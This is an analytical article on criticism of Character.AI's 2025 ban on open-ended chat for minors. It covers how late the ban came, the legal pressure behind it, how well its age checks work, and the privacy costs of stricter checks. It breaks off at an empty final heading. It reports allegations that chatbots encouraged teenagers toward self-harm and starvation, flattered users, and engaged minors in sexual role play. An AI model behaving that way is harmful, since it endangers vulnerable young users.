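# Criticism of Karandeep Anand's teen-safety measures at Character.AI

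## What Character.AI changed for teenagers under Karandeep Anand

Character.AI is a chatbot service where people talk with artificial characters, such as video-game heroes, imitations of celebrities, language tutors, romantic partners and characters that users invent. On 29 October 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, in which a user can type anything to a character and the conversation has no set end. The company completed the ban in late November. Minors kept their accounts and other parts of the service. Critics objected that the ban had come too late and under legal pressure, that teenagers could get round it, and that it left adults exposed to the same product.

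### The service and its young users

Character Technologies, of Menlo Park, California, runs the service. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Anyone with an account can make a character. According to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, the user picks the character's avatar and voice, decides whether other people may talk to it, and converses with it by text, voice message or call. Users can also talk to characters that strangers have made. CNN (2025) noted that, unlike those of general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, the characters' replies resemble role play, with gestures and facial expressions written into the lines. CNN also found a character named "Therapist", described in its profile as a licensed professional, alongside a disclaimer that it was not a real person. Newsday reported that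 the company advertised characters on Google Play that "hear you, understand you and remember you".

Character.AI can serve as an AI companion, a chatbot that someone designs or uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Dominic Perella, the company's acting chief executive in December 2024, told TechCrunch that it was an entertainment company and did not aim to connect people with companions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advocates sensible use of digital media, still reviewed the product as a companion and recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Both descriptions can be true, since teenagers can use the same chat window to act out a vampire story or to confide in a chatbot as a friend.

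The focus on fandom made the service popular with teenagers, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, and unlike many companion services, it had not launched with an adults-only limit. Basic use was free, and the minimum age was 13 in the United States, though Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, gives 16. The company distinguished minors from adults by the birthdate users entered at sign-up, which it did not verify.

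That reliance makes the number of minors on the service uncertain. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in October 2025, according to the Ars Technica article *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Anand told The Verge that "sub-10 percent" of users reported being under 18, or fewer than two million people, and that the company could not learn the real figure until it began using a new age-detection model. He said the share had fallen after earlier restrictions sent some minors to less safe platforms. Giella later reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that minors held more than 2.1 million of about 21 million US accounts. That figure counts registered accounts in one country, not people active in a given month, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anand's estimate.

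### What Anand inherited

Google hired Character.AI's two founders in 2024 and licensed the company's language-model technology in a deal that valued the startup at $2.5 billion, according to The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025). Perella ran the company in the interim. Character.AI announced Anand's appointment on 20 June 2025 (Zeff, 2025, *Character.AI taps Meta’s former VP of business products as CEO*). He had advised its board for the previous nine months, and People Matters' *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO* described his role in product strategy and user experience as key. By that count he began advising around September 2024, just before the company introduced the first of the teen-safety measures he later inherited as chief executive, but how much say he had in them is not known.

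Character.AI made the first of these changes in October 2024. On the day the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, filed a wrongful-death suit, the company introduced measures meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025).

In December 2024 the company moved teenagers to a separate language model. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), it said the aim was to steer the model away from certain responses, "reducing the likelihood" of sensitive or suggestive content. Minors also got a narrower choice of characters and conversations. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that a link to a crisis line appeared when a chat touched on suicide or self-harm,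 and that all users, including adults, got a reminder after an hour of talking.

The last measure Anand inherited was Parental Insights, a weekly email to parents that the company launched on 25 March 2025. It listed a teenager's average daily time on the platform, the characters the teenager had talked to most that week, and the time spent with each, but not what anyone had said. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) explained that the teenager had to switch it on by entering a parent's email address.

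Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI’s New Parental Controls Are Comically Easy for Kids to Bypass*, tested the report with a decoy account registered to a minor. One safeguard worked, as the parent's address received a notice when the "teen" turned the report off. But the tester could also sign out and switch to a new account with no report attached, which triggered no immediate notice. Creating that account took little more than a working email address. A company spokesperson had told CBS News in December that the site had tools to stop people who failed the age question from trying again. Those tools would not catch a teenager who entered an adult's birthdate the first time.

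The report was also limited because it kept the chats private. A character's name and picture may reveal little about the conversation, and Harrison Dupré cited users who said innocuous cartoon characters had made unprompted sexual overtures. A list of favourite characters could therefore falsely reassure a parent. Harrison Dupré did not argue for giving parents transcripts, which could embarrass or even endanger a child who had confided in a bot. The figures for time spent were more useful. Julia Freeland Fisher, who researches education at the Clayton Christensen Institute, told Axios that seeing heavy use would help parents if they knew it was associated with risks to well-being, but was more worried about everyday emotional reliance on chatbots than about the extreme cases in the news.

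All of these measures for minors relied on self-declared age. A 14-year-old who had claimed to be 20 got the adult model, and that child's parent could not get a report.

In an introductory note to users in June 2025, Anand listed a "less overbearing" safety filter among his top priorities, and he told CNN that the existing one might censor a mention of blood in vampire fan fiction. He also said that the company was "doubling down" on trust and safety. These aims are compatible, because a filter that better accounted for context could block more harmful material and less harmless material. Both aims assume that users will keep chatting while the company polices the content. The measures he announced four months later dropped that assumption for minors.

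### The measures of 29 October 2025

The announcement had five parts. The first, which took effect immediately, limited users under 18 to two hours a day of open-ended chat, and the company said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. Company executives had earlier said that the average user spent about two hours a day on the platform, according to Harrison Dupré, so the later reductions mattered more than the opening limit, which would have affected only those who chatted more than average. A spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, presented the gradual approach as deliberate and told KQED, in *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, that the company had consulted specialists in teen online safety and had given young users lists of other forums and mental-health resources. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, still feared that losing the chatbots could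 put some children at risk of self-harm, and asked the state to issue a public warning.

The second part was the ban, with a deadline of 25 November. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* quoted Anand as saying the company would remove minors' ability to engage in "any open-ended chats with AI on our platform". SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) quoted the company's explanation that it acted after news reports and questions from regulators about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company met its deadline. Silberling's *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* (2025) reported on 25 November that users under 18 could no longer access the chatbots as of that week.

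Third, the company promised age assurance, which means any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Until then, it had relied on the age users gave. The new system combined the company's own model, which estimates users' ages from their behaviour and other data, with checks by Persona, an identity-verification firm.

The fourth part was a set of other formats for minors, planned to include videos, stories and streams featuring the characters. On 25 November the company added Stories, which lets users set up and steer scenes between AI characters. The company called it "our first new format created specifically to enhance their experience", Local News Matters reported. Minors also kept an interactive feed and the tools Imagine, AvatarFX and Streams, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

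Teenagers could still read their old chats. Anand told Mashable that they could use them to generate short audio and video stories with their favourite chatbots, and insisted that violent or sexual material the filters had missed would not carry over. Reports conflict on whether teenagers could still make characters. The Verge reported that they could, while Ars Technica reported that they could neither create chatbots nor talk to them. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a company statement that gives videos, stories and streams as examples, which does not settle the point.

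Anand acknowledged to The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on the remaining features than on chat, and for that reason called the ban a "very, very bold move".

### The safety lab and the measures of 2026

The fifth part of the announcement was the AI Safety Lab, a nonprofit that would study the safety of AI made for entertainment. The company called the lab independent but would fund it, at least at first, and initially staff it with its own employees. Anand told The Verge that he wanted it to become "an industry partnership, not a Character entity". He promised details of outside partners within weeks or months. According to eWeek, the company planned to invite academics, policymakers and other technology firms, and did not disclose how much money it would provide.

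It is unclear whether the lab ever opened. Neither of the company's announcements from the autumn of 2026 mentions it. The first, *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026), claims that the company was "leading the industry in AI safety", which would have been a natural place to mention a working lab. But the post is short and mainly about Anand's departure, so the omission is weak evidence that the plan lapsed.

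Character.AI outlined further safety measures earlier in 2026. According to Giella, the company planned to strengthen its monitoring of conversations, let users block one another, and direct users who expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm to support. In Giella's summary, these measures apply to users in general rather than specifically to minors.

Anand left soon afterwards. On 18 September 2026 Disney named him its first company-wide chief technology officer, starting on 2 October, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026). The article noted that Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter a year earlier over unauthorised use of Disney characters. Character.AI expected members of its technical team to follow him. On 12 October the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for Chapter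 11, the US bankruptcy procedure under which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale.

The ban divided even the lawyers for the families who sued the company. Matthew Bergman said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that in 30 years of litigation he had seen no other company take responsibility in this way. Kathleen Farley of the tech trade group Chamber of Progress praised the company for setting its own boundaries. Meetali Jain, executive director of the Tech Justice Law Project, called the ban a "good first step" that should have come before the product's release, and Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, called the age checks "meaningless" unless the company explained how they would work. State attorneys general raised the protection of minors again in October 2026, when they told the bankruptcy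 court what any sale must address. Few of these people dispute that minors should be kept out of open-ended chat. They disagree about whether the company deserves credit for acting so late and under such pressure, whether its age checks can keep minors out, and what it still owes to adults and to the teenagers it cut off.

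## Whether the ban came too late and only under legal pressure

Critics said that Character.AI should have barred minors from open-ended chat much earlier, and that it acted because of lawsuits and regulators rather than concern for children. These claims need separate evidence, because a company can act late out of concern or early to avoid lawsuits.

### How late the ban was

Sewell Setzer III died in early 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October in federal court in Florida. According to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that the company had failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship between her son and a chatbot, that the relationship made him withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. On 30 October 2025, the day after the company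 announced the ban, Garcia said in NBC News' *Mom who sued Character.AI over son's suicide* that it came "about three years too late".

The three years in Garcia's criticism go back roughly to the launch of the service, which the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) dates to 16 September 2022, so she was objecting to the original decision to admit children. Meetali Jain, one of her lawyers, told Bloomberg Law in an interview carried by Bloomberg Government that age limits should have been part of the release strategy. Adults-only limits are common among companion services, according to The Verge, so Jain was asking for an ordinary precaution.

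An adults-only rule in 2022 would probably have relied on self-declared age, so a 14-year-old could have lied to get in. It would still have kept out children who gave their real birthdates. Nobody can say whether the rule would have changed what happened to Setzer, and no court ruled on whether the chatbots caused his death. The argument that the ban came too late depends only on whether the company could have foreseen the risk, not on such a ruling. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the founders knew the product was not ready at launch.

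A less demanding standard would measure the delay from Garcia's suit. The company then spent a year trying to make chat safer for teenagers, with a separate model, a narrower range of characters and reports to parents. That approach was defensible if the controls worked. But Mashable reported that online-safety advocates who tested the platform in spring 2025 had logged hundreds of harmful interactions, including violence and sexual exploitation. The company also reviewed a September report, co-published by the advocacy group Heat Initiative, on chats with test accounts registered to minors. It concluded that some of the chats broke its rules and others did not, and it refined some of its content-classification software.

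About six weeks later, Character.AI justified the ban by saying that open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if content controls worked perfectly. If that is right, a year of improving the controls could not have been enough. The company's defence has to be that it did not yet know this, and Anand argued roughly that.

### The pressure before the announcement

Two more families filed a joint suit in December 2024, CNN reported, accusing the company of providing sexual content to their children and encouraging self-harm and violence. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case denied key motions to dismiss it, according to a timeline by AI CERTs, a certification company. NBC News reported that the judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. The ruling did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true. By late October the case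 was in discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents.

On 25 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions wrote to about a dozen AI companies, including Character Technologies, warning them, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They were responding mainly to Meta, whose internal documents had approved romantic role play between chatbots and children. The letter also named Character.AI, over a lawsuit alleging that one of its chatbots had suggested a teenager should kill his parents.

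More parents sued Character.AI in mid-September, six weeks before the announcement. Garcia testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 September. In her written statement, she argued that the companies had intentionally designed their chatbots to hook children, with humanlike mannerisms, constant validation and a detailed memory of what each child had said (Garcia, 2025). By the end of October, five families had sued the company, two of them over a child's suicide. The journalist Rachel Metz reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had by then also opened an investigation into Character.AI and several larger companies.

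California passed its chatbot law, SB 243, in October. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites it as one of the rules that age checks for chatbots would have to satisfy. The Verge described the law as requiring developers to make clear that a chatbot is not human, a much weaker measure than a ban on chat for minors. On 28 October, the day before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter federal bill, the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. According to Gizmodo, the parents' testimony to Congress prompted the bill.

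### What critics concluded about the motive

In the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI's New Age Restriction* (2025), Jain called the ban "a classic move in the tech industry's playbook". She said companies launch products quickly and worldwide, harm young people, and then change as little as they can. Her organisation credited the ban to its original lawsuit, the state investigations and the newer cases. The organisation had an interest in showing that litigation works, but the dates are consistent with its account.

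Josh Golin, executive director of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, was more concerned with whether the promise would last. In Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI’s Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), he called the announcement promising and credited it to Garcia and other parents. But he said that companies such as Instagram had made similar announcements when facing "government pressure and bad PR" and had usually failed to live up to them. He therefore wanted a law binding every AI company. On this view, the motive matters because a company that acts under pressure may go back on its promise once the pressure eases.

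Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, pointed out that the announcement cited regulators and news reports but never mentioned the lawsuits. It also cited no internal safety research. The second omission is more telling, because a company acting on its own findings would have had good reason to mention them, while defendants seldom discuss pending cases. Anand declined to comment on the suits when The New York Times asked.

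The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) also thought the timing suggested "something more pragmatic" than concern about emotional dependency. IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* reproduced a post in which the consumer group Public Citizen called the decision "belated" and noted that it followed several lawsuits. Garcia was more qualified, telling NBC News that she did not think the company had acted "just because they're good corporate citizens", which allows that concern may have played some part alongside the pressure.

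### The case for giving the company credit

Matthew Bergman praised the company for taking responsibility while he was still suing it on behalf of several families, which makes his praise harder to dismiss. He also told NBC News that the ban "never would have happened" if Garcia and other parents had not come forward, and that the company was "late to the game" but now seemed much more serious.

Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress defended the ban as legitimate self-regulation. She compared it to the film and video-game industries' own age ratings, and said the First Amendment encourages private companies to choose their audience. She also said that more companies could adopt age checks in response to government investigations and the public outcry caused by the litigation. Her defence therefore does not depend on Character.AI having acted without outside pressure, since film ratings can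 be useful to parents even if studios adopt them to avoid government regulation.

Anand told Metz that the company would eventually have stopped minors from using these features anyway, and that nobody knew what long, open-ended chats do over time: "We don't know whether they're good or bad." He told Mashable that the ban was not a response to specific safety concerns and called it "the right thing to do" given the unanswered questions. He also cited OpenAI's acknowledgement, after a teenage user's suicide, that long conversations can become unpredictable. Harrison Dupré quoted his comments to The New York Times, in which he again called the ban bold and said there were better ways than chatbots to entertain teenagers.

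Anand was most direct in November 2025, when he told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the legal cases. He pointed to research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. He said one contributing factor was new evidence that the long-term impact of talking to chatbots "could be unhealthy, or is not fully understood". WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* gives another reason, that Anand had seen teenagers using the bots for hours, and quotes him as saying the ban "wasn't a very hard decision".

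If uncertainty about long-term effects justified the ban, it also justified one in 2022, when researchers knew even less. Anand can better defend the timing by citing the newer evidence about sycophancy and long conversations, because that is something that had changed. It is harder for him to present the hours of use as a discovery, because the company could measure how long people chatted and its executives had quoted figures for average use before the ban.

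Anand told TechCrunch, in an interview that BusinessGhana republished, that he expected the ban to drive away more under-18 users, after earlier restrictions had already reduced their number. No law then in force required the ban, and TechCrunch said the company was acting before regulators forced it to.

### What the timing can establish

Pressure came before the decision, and the company cited questions from regulators as one reason for it in its announcement. If Anand's statement to TIME is also accurate, the company was influenced by regulators but not by the lawsuits. That is possible but hard to believe, since the suits, the parents' testimony and the official inquiries concerned the same alleged harms. The suits could also have influenced the company by giving it information, because a chief executive who reads detailed allegations about children may come to worry about those children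 as well as about damages.

Two details weaken the simplest version of the criticism, that the company acted only under legal pressure. Anand gave his interview to Metz on 28 October, the day the senators announced their bill, so the bill's introduction did not prompt the decision, though the company may have seen it coming. He also told TechCrunch that the company had been building alternatives to chat for "almost seven months", so the work would have begun around the start of April 2025, after the first two suits but before the May ruling, the attorneys general's letter and the September suits.

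However, the alternatives do not show that the company had planned a ban since April, because it released several of them in June as new entertainment features while still offering minors open-ended chat. In August Anand defended that chat to Wired, in remarks Harrison Dupré quoted, saying the app's disclaimers made clear it was role play, so users would not treat a character as an actual companion. These remarks make it more likely that the company decided on the ban in the last two or three months before the announcement, when the pressure was greatest, although executives sometimes defend a product in public while planning to withdraw it.

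OpenAI, Google and Meta offer a rough comparison because they received the same letter from the attorneys general and faced the same federal investigation. NBC News reported that Meta and OpenAI added safeguards, while The Verge observed that OpenAI and Google were heavily courting young users with ChatGPT and Gemini. The shared pressure therefore does not explain why Character.AI went further. The families' lawsuits might, since they threatened a company of about 70 people more than they would have threatened Google. Other possible explanations are Anand's judgment and the fact that his company had other entertainment products to offer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed to its cash shortage. This confirms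 that the legal threat was serious, but it need not have been the only reason for the ban.

Internal records could settle much of this, especially board minutes and product plans that show when someone first proposed ending chat for minors and why. A proposal from spring 2025 based on research or usage data would support Anand, while one first made after the September suits, in a discussion of liability, would support Jain. Drafts of the announcement could show whether the company removed references to the suits, although legal privilege would probably protect its lawyers' advice.

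### How the family suits ended

Garcia's case might have brought such records into open court, but it ended ten weeks after the announcement. A court filing of 7 January 2026 shows that she had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, Duffy reported. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan (2026) described the agreement as "in principle" in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The parties asked the Florida court to pause the case while they drafted formal documents, according to ArcaMax. The court dismissed it and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement terms were not immediately available.

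Later reports disagree about the year of the settlement. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) says the company agreed to settle the five cases "earlier this year", but Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) says Garcia's suit settled "last year". The date on the court filing supports CNN's account.

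About a week after the settlement became public, Character.AI and Bergman's law centre issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. The statement is weaker evidence than Bergman's remarks in October because the two sides had agreed to work together by the time they issued it.

The states have some company records. In October 2026, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They cited the company's own count of its US accounts, which shows how many people the product reached but not why the company changed it.

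The settlements did not test Golin's prediction that companies relax when pressure eases, because the legal pressure continued. Kentucky sued the day after the settlement filing, and Pennsylvania sued later. The ban was still in force in spring 2026, when Anand described it in The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand* and repeated his support for the GUARD Act. But he had also told TIME that he expected to bring the banned form of chat back for minors "at some point", once the technology allowed more safeguards. He and Golin did agree on the need for a law, and he told TIME that "this has to be regulated."

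### Anand's share of the delay

Anand became chief executive a little over four months before he announced the ban. The service had by then been open to teenagers for almost three years, so any mistake in admitting minors in the first place was not his. The founders ran it for roughly the first two of those years, including when Setzer used it, and Dominic Perella then ran it until Anand took over. Kentucky sued the company and its founders but not Anand.

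Anand shared responsibility for what came later. The company says he had advised its board since about September 2024. In the Media Brain interview, he said he had been involved for "16 to 18 months", which would place the start nearer the end of that year. By either account, he was involved before the company introduced parental reports and while it was defending Garcia's suit. It is not known how strongly he argued for or against tighter limits as an adviser.

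As chief executive, Anand had the authority to act, and he knew of the suits from the start. CNN reported that the company had brought him in partly to improve its reputation on safety, yet one of his first stated priorities was a less intrusive filter. He stressed to TIME that Garcia's suit predated him. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames him for her son's death, but he inherited the case with the company, so it may still have influenced him. The delay that was clearly his lasted from June to October 2025, when he ended a practice his predecessors had allowed for years.

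## Whether the ban keeps minors out

The ban affects only minors Character.AI can identify. Critics doubted that its new age checks would find enough of the children who had lied about their birthdates, and Kentucky's attorney general alleged within weeks that children were still getting in.

### How the company looks for minors

The process still starts with self-declared age. Anyone who gives an age under 18 gets the minors' version of the service, without open-ended chat.

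For everyone else, the company runs its age-estimating model. According to The Verge, the model evaluates both existing and new accounts, and infers age partly from the types of characters a user chooses. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, listed the other inputs as login information, activity on the platform and signals from third parties. Users classed as adults do not have to do anything, while those classed as minors get the minors' version, whatever birthdate they gave.

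An adult whom the model wrongly flags as a minor can appeal by taking a selfie. If the selfie check fails, Persona, the outside verifier, asks for an identity document. Persona keeps it for a week, and Character.AI said it never sees the document. These details date from October and November 2025, when the company was introducing the system, and it may have changed the process since.

Persona recommends roughly this order to its customers in general. Its *Verifying Age* advises them to start with easy methods, such as estimating age from a selfie, and to ask for government identification only when necessary. It also warns that "no single technology provides perfect accuracy across all populations and use cases."

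The ban can catch minors posing as adults only if the model flags them, because Persona checks no one else. Persona can clear adults flagged by mistake, but however accurate it is, it cannot find minors the model missed. The selfie check can also wrongly clear minors the model flagged, because some 17-year-olds look 18.

A user's choice of characters is also an unreliable clue to age. Many adults enjoy cartoon characters, and the model could overestimate the age of a teenager who seeks out romantic characters. That would be a serious weakness, since sexual and romantic chats with children were among the critics' main concerns. The other signals may correct for it.

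In late November 2025, PiunikaWeb reported that the company was running the age checks only in the United States and introducing them gradually even there. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said their apps worked as before. In January 2026, a company spokesperson defending the ban still described it as covering users under 18 "in the U.S." If that wording was exact, a 15-year-old in Toronto could have kept chatting after the November deadline without lying.

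### What the error rates would mean

A hypothetical example shows how much the ban depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose 18 million users say they are adults, but 5 percent of them, or 900,000, are minors. If the model catches 80 percent of those minors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the adults, 180,000 minors would keep chatting, and 342,000 adults would have to prove their age or give up chat. About a third of the people flagged would be adults.

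The company could reduce one type of error, but increase the other, by changing the confidence score at which the model flags an account. A stricter setting might catch 95 percent of the minors, missing only 45,000, but wrongly flag 10 percent of the adults, or 1.71 million. Appeals add errors too. If a tenth of the 720,000 minors caught at the first setting took a selfie and passed, another 72,000 would get chat back, bringing the number of minors still chatting to 252,000.

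The 18 million is roughly realistic, since SiliconANGLE put minors at about 10 percent of the service's 20 million users. The other figures are made up. The 5 percent would be especially hard to replace with a real number, because the company's count of minors doesn't include those who pose as adults. If the true share were 10 percent, the same model at its first setting would miss 360,000 minors.

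### What the account figures show

The company counted more than 2.1 million declared minors among the more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025. Bot Mutiny cites both numbers from the states' notice, which the attorneys general filed in bankruptcy court on 14 October 2026. The states took them from Kentucky's complaint.

Minors opened at least 2.1 million accounts, because that figure leaves out every child who claimed to be an adult. The states argued that the service lacked adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025, so the company had probably classified a significant amount of minors' data as adults' data. The number of children using the service could still be lower than 2.1 million, because one teenager can open several accounts, many accounts lie unused, and some of the people who opened them have since turned 18.

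It also dates from before the ban, when teenagers could give their real age and still use open-ended chat. A larger share of minors may now claim to be adults.

The figure also supports the company's side. Even if the new model identified no minors, the ban would still take chat away from the many who had given their real ages. A ban that some teenagers evade can still protect most of the others. But the evaders may be the teenagers most attached to their chatbots, since they have the strongest reason to lie. In that case, the share of harm the ban prevented would be smaller than the share of minors it removed.

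### What Kentucky and the other states allege

ParentsTogether, a parents' group that had researched the platform's risks, shared Garcia's objection that the company had not explained its age checks. It called the announcement an important recognition of those risks but said it "lacks clarity on how it will be enforced moving forward." The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, called the changes wise in *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025) and urged other companies to follow, but noted that nobody had yet seen how effective they would be.

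The company partly answers Garcia by describing which kinds of data the model uses and when Persona becomes involved. But a parent can't tell from this description whether a particular 14-year-old is likely to get through, because that also requires knowing how often the model fails.

In a complaint on 8 January 2026, about six weeks after the ban took full effect, the Kentucky Attorney General alleged that children could still "easily access open-ended chats" by entering a false birthdate, among other workarounds. He also said the restriction applied only to users who reported being under 18, although he acknowledged that the company claimed to have introduced age assurance.

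If the restriction depended only on the ages users reported, the age model had no effect and the company had misdescribed its own system. A weaker criticism is that a child can get in with a false birthdate and the model takes too long to remove them. This is more plausible, because the model relies partly on a user's activity and a new account has little of it. A child might chat for hours or weeks before the company noticed.

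Kentucky offered little evidence for either version in that part of the complaint, citing only the company's own announcement and describing no test of the checks. It accessed many of the web pages cited elsewhere in the complaint in October and November 2025, before the ban was complete, so the complaint's material on what the chatbots said to children is mainly evidence about the earlier service. The allegation may still be correct, and no court has ruled on it.

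A company spokesperson replied that Character.AI had invested significantly in safety features for minors and had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat. According to the statement in Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), the company had been in regular contact with the attorney general's office for months and was disappointed that he had chosen to sue. Giella reported that when the company announced the ban, it also described its measures as in many respects "more conservative than our peers." These are reasonable answers to the charge that the company did not take safety seriously, but they do not address the charge about false birthdates, since a company can adopt a stricter rule than its competitors and still enforce it badly.

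In October 2026, Kentucky refiled the complaint without redactions. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several conversations that the state dated to 2025. In one, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user unhappy about their appearance and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. Kentucky said at least some of the users were children, but it did not give every user's age, and the circumstances of the chats are unclear. One example, a user's email complaining to the company about an aggressive chatbot, dates from March 2025, eight months before the ban.

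These conversations are relevant to how much harm a missed child might suffer, but not to how many children the checks miss. The same is true of Common Sense Media's assessment, which Kentucky dates to April 2025 and cites for its claims about sexual role play, drugs and violence. The nonprofit rated the service an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the states' notice. The rating is a strong argument for keeping teenagers out of chat, but it can't show whether the company has done so, because the service still openly admitted them at the time.

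Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the platform after Kentucky's new filing and could not reproduce the behaviour the state had described. This is mild evidence that the chatbots had improved, although Oberoi did not say how many conversations the trial involved, and one person's attempts could easily miss a rare failure. The trial also did not test whether the service would admit a child.

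In the states' notice, the attorneys general said that the ban applied only to users whom the company accurately identified as minors, that users could circumvent it, and that it did not cover Stories. The first criticism would be true of any age limit, and its importance depends on how often the company mistakes minors for adults. The second describes a possibility, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) likewise expresses concern that the measures "could be circumvented." Neither criticism includes a count of minors who got past the ban.

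The states had more information than the critics of October 2025. Several had been investigating the company since the 2024 lawsuit, and they told the court they had found possible violations, including insufficient age assurance. But their clearest statement about age checks covers 2022 through 2025, and the new system existed only for the last weeks of that period. They also wanted any buyer to use more than self-declared birthdates, which the company says it already does.

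### Stories and the minors who stay

Unlike the allegation about false birthdays, the complaint about Stories concerns children whom the company has correctly identified as underage. Kentucky alleges that minors can use the feature to set up "stories of explicit and romantic relationships and violence." The Record reported both allegations as part of the state's case that the reforms were inadequate.

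The ban never covered Stories, so minors' access to it does not show that the ban failed. The company said it was worried about open-ended chat itself, whatever its content. A plausible reason to allow Stories but forbid chat is that a scene between two other characters may be less likely to become a substitute for a friend, since the teenager directs it from outside and no character has to address the teenager.

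The ban does not change the content of Stories, which still depends on the company's filters. Kentucky's allegation about that content is broad enough to cover both the romance and violence found in novels for teenagers, such as a first kiss or a sword fight, and explicit sexual scenes, which would be much more serious. Its paragraph about Stories gives no examples, so it is hard to tell which of these the state found. If explicit scenes did reach minors in Stories, the company could not blame a false birthdate, because it offered them the feature knowing how old they were.

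Character.AI's minimum age is 13, but Kentucky alleges that the company lacks effective checks to keep younger children off the service. An 11-year-old who claims to be 15 would lose open-ended chat under the ban but keep Stories. Nolan reported that the company intended its new system to sort users into the correct age brackets, which could also help identify children under 13. Kentucky further alleges that the company failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13 and used minors' personal disclosures to improve its model, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). According to the complaint, the company tracks usage by age group, including children under 13, which would mean it had some idea that they were using the service.

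### The privacy cost of stricter checks

The surest way to find more minors would be to ask every user for proof of age. In the invented example, that would mean checking all 17.1 million adults instead of the 342,000 whom the model wrongly flagged. Many would have good reason to object, because people use the service for romance and to confide about their mental health. Some would not want to show identification, even to an outside firm that promises to delete it within a week. Adults without identity documents might lose access.

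Estimating age from behaviour spares most adults that step, but the company has to analyse what people do on the platform, and perhaps combine it with data from elsewhere, to guess something they may not have wanted to reveal. According to Persona's guidance, regulators increasingly expect companies to show that they handle such data only as needed and with restraint.

Character.AI's bankruptcy has made that concern more pressing. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the company planned to auction users' chats along with their profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores it had assigned to flagged users. Those scores may have nothing to do with age, but the planned sale shows that a company's private judgments about its users can end up on the market. An estimate that someone is a 14-year-old posing as an adult would be a sensitive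 judgment. Any stricter system would therefore need firm limits on what the company keeps. For instance, the company could record only that a user had passed, and delete the selfie, the document and the evidence behind the estimate.

### What would settle the question

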